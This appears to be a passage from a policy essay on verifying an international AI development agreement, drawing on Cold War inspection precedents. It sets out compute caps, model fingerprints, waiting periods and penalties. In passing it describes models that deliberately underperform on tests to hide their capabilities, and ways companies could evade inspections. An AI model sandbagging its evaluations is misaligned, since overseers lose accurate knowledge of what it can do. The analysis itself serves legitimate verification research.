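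Rivals have admitted each other's inspectors before. Under a 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and checked what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Neither group inspected the missile designs. *Local detours on a narrow path* adds that the IAEA conducts treaty inspections in China alongside Chinese nuclear agencies. China is a recognised nuclear power and offers only civilian facilities for inspection, so these inspections show that it will admit outsiders to some sites, but not that it would admit them to its most sensitive ones.

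In the most likely compromise, each country would keep its own evaluators inside its companies and let the other country's inspectors count chips and check results at a neutral data centre.

### What each level of agreement needs

The four levels of agreement that Amodei proposed require very different inspections:

| Level | What inspectors must confirm | Most useful methods | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
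| Ban on dangerous uses | Released models refuse to help, and states don't misuse their own | Tests of public models, intelligence | Secret use on a few servers |
| Shared testing | The tested model is the one released | Fingerprints, neutral data centre | Models that hide their abilities |
| Speed limit | AI isn't improving its successors too fast | Inspectors inside companies | No agreed measure |
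| Full pause | No large training run is under way | Registers, network limits, intelligence | Secret clusters |

Chinese models are easier to check at the first level than American ones, because anyone can download an open-weight model and test it. But no realistic system would detect a weapons laboratory using a model on two servers.

Shared testing is probably the most practical way to verify compliance for now. When a model passes the tests, the developer could publish its fingerprint, and anyone with access to the released weights could check that they match it. The tests would still miss a model that underperforms on purpose, or one that a company uses internally and never declares.

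A pause would be easier to check at declared sites than a speed limit, because inspectors would only have to find large training runs, not judge how much progress each one made. But a pause would also make secret clusters more valuable, since even a modest run could put its operator ahead of everyone who had stopped.

### Why self-improvement is harder to count than missiles

The Cold War agreements worked best when they limited things that the other side could see. The 1972 agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) limited missile launchers, and each country promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them.

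The 1963 test ban excluded underground nuclear tests because the two sides couldn't agree on how to verify them. The United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to distinguish these tests from earthquakes, and the Soviet Union offered at most three. The treaty banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. An AI agreement could similarly limit only the largest data centres. That would be easier to check, but it wouldn't restrict the research done inside them.

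Nuclear safeguards depend on accounting for nuclear material. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, and it can weigh what enters and leaves a plant. Even so, before 1991 Iraq ran part of a secret weapons programme at a site that inspectors visited regularly, in buildings they didn't enter.

Inspectors could account for chip-hours in much the same way, but a chip-hour can produce a breakthrough or nothing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes recursive self-improvement as a system fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor. That defines only the end of the process, and a speed limit would need a number for every earlier stage.

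The available numbers are poor substitutes. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, according to Freedom Bunker. Suppose this saves 80% of the time staff used to spend on coding, and coding took up a share c of all research time. Research then goes

1 ÷ (1 − 0.8c)

times as fast. If coding was a quarter of the work, research is 25% faster. If it was nine-tenths, research is about 3.6 times as fast. The same published figure could therefore fit either side of a limit set at twice human speed.

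### Substitutes for a speedometer

Since nobody can measure the rate directly, a treaty would have to limit things that affect it. Amodei concedes that limits on inputs may be "gameable", as The New Indian Express notes.

A cap on research compute is the simplest option. Inspectors would divide a company's chips between research and serving customers, and limit the research share. A company with a million chips and a cap of 400,000 could raise its research compute by a quarter if it passed off 100,000 chips' worth of research as work for customers. It could also have a friendly start-up run experiments as a paying customer. A fixed cap would also allow faster progress each year as methods become more efficient, so the parties would have to lower it repeatedly.

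AI Frontiers would have inspectors review the jobs that use the most compute, limit how long AI agents may work alone, and forbid them from starting training runs. Companies could respond by splitting up large jobs or paying a person to approve whatever the agents proposed. An inspector on site might notice that someone had approved 400 experiments in one morning, which a meter would not show.

Waiting periods are easier to check, because the only question is whether a new model is working on its successor. But Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait exempts safety work, and the same experiment can often make a model both safer and more capable, so inspectors would have to judge the real purpose of such experiments.

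The pact could instead limit how much more capable each model may be than the last, and use tests to check. A company that wanted to look slow could train its models to do badly on the tests, or submit a weaker model and keep the best one for its own researchers.

A treaty could combine several of these measures, so that to cheat, a company would have to falsify its compute records, waiting periods and test scores consistently. This would make cheating harder, but it would also open far more of honest companies' research to inspection.

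### After a breach

Most findings would be ambiguous at first. A data centre might draw more power than its declared work required because someone was cheating or because the cooling was faulty. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for clarification, then escalating to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of the cluster, and partial penalties. The parties would also have to decide whether a company had acted alone. Requiring governments and cloud providers to report violations would help, because any that should have noticed a violation but didn't report it would probably be complicit.

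If one party seriously breached the agreement, the others could resume their own development, impose sanctions, cut off chip supplies or withdraw shared benefits. Resuming development is the most believable threat, though it would end the agreement.

The penalty has to grow as the chance of detection falls. In the bargaining example, China gained 20 points by racing while the United States slowed down, and winning was worth 100. If inspectors have a 62% chance of catching China, the penalty must exceed 20 ÷ 0.62, or about 32 points. At a 10% chance it must exceed 200, which is twice the value of winning. Washington probably could not threaten a penalty that large without risking a war.

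AI Frontiers suggests that if either country refused inspections, the other could slow it by sabotaging its chip suppliers or corrupting its training data. China might not be able to tell such an attack from preparation for a larger one. It could also retaliate against data centres that were obeying the agreement, so sabotage is a poor substitute for penalties that both governments accepted in advance.

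The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a penalty of this kind. A party that accused Iran of a serious breach could bring back United Nations sanctions after 30 days, and no member of the Security Council could veto their return. Britain, France and Germany used this power in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month, although Russia and China refused to recognise them. An AI agreement could similarly cut off rented chips unless the parties voted to keep them running.

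Responses to violations have often been slow. American satellites spotted an illegal Soviet radar station near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and Moscow admitted the violation six years later. The station could still be dismantled then, but a country can copy an AI model and store it away from the site where it was trained. If inspectors found the hidden cluster halfway through its 180 days, it would already have performed about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Even if they seized all 10,000 chips, the country could still have a copy of the model on a drive elsewhere.
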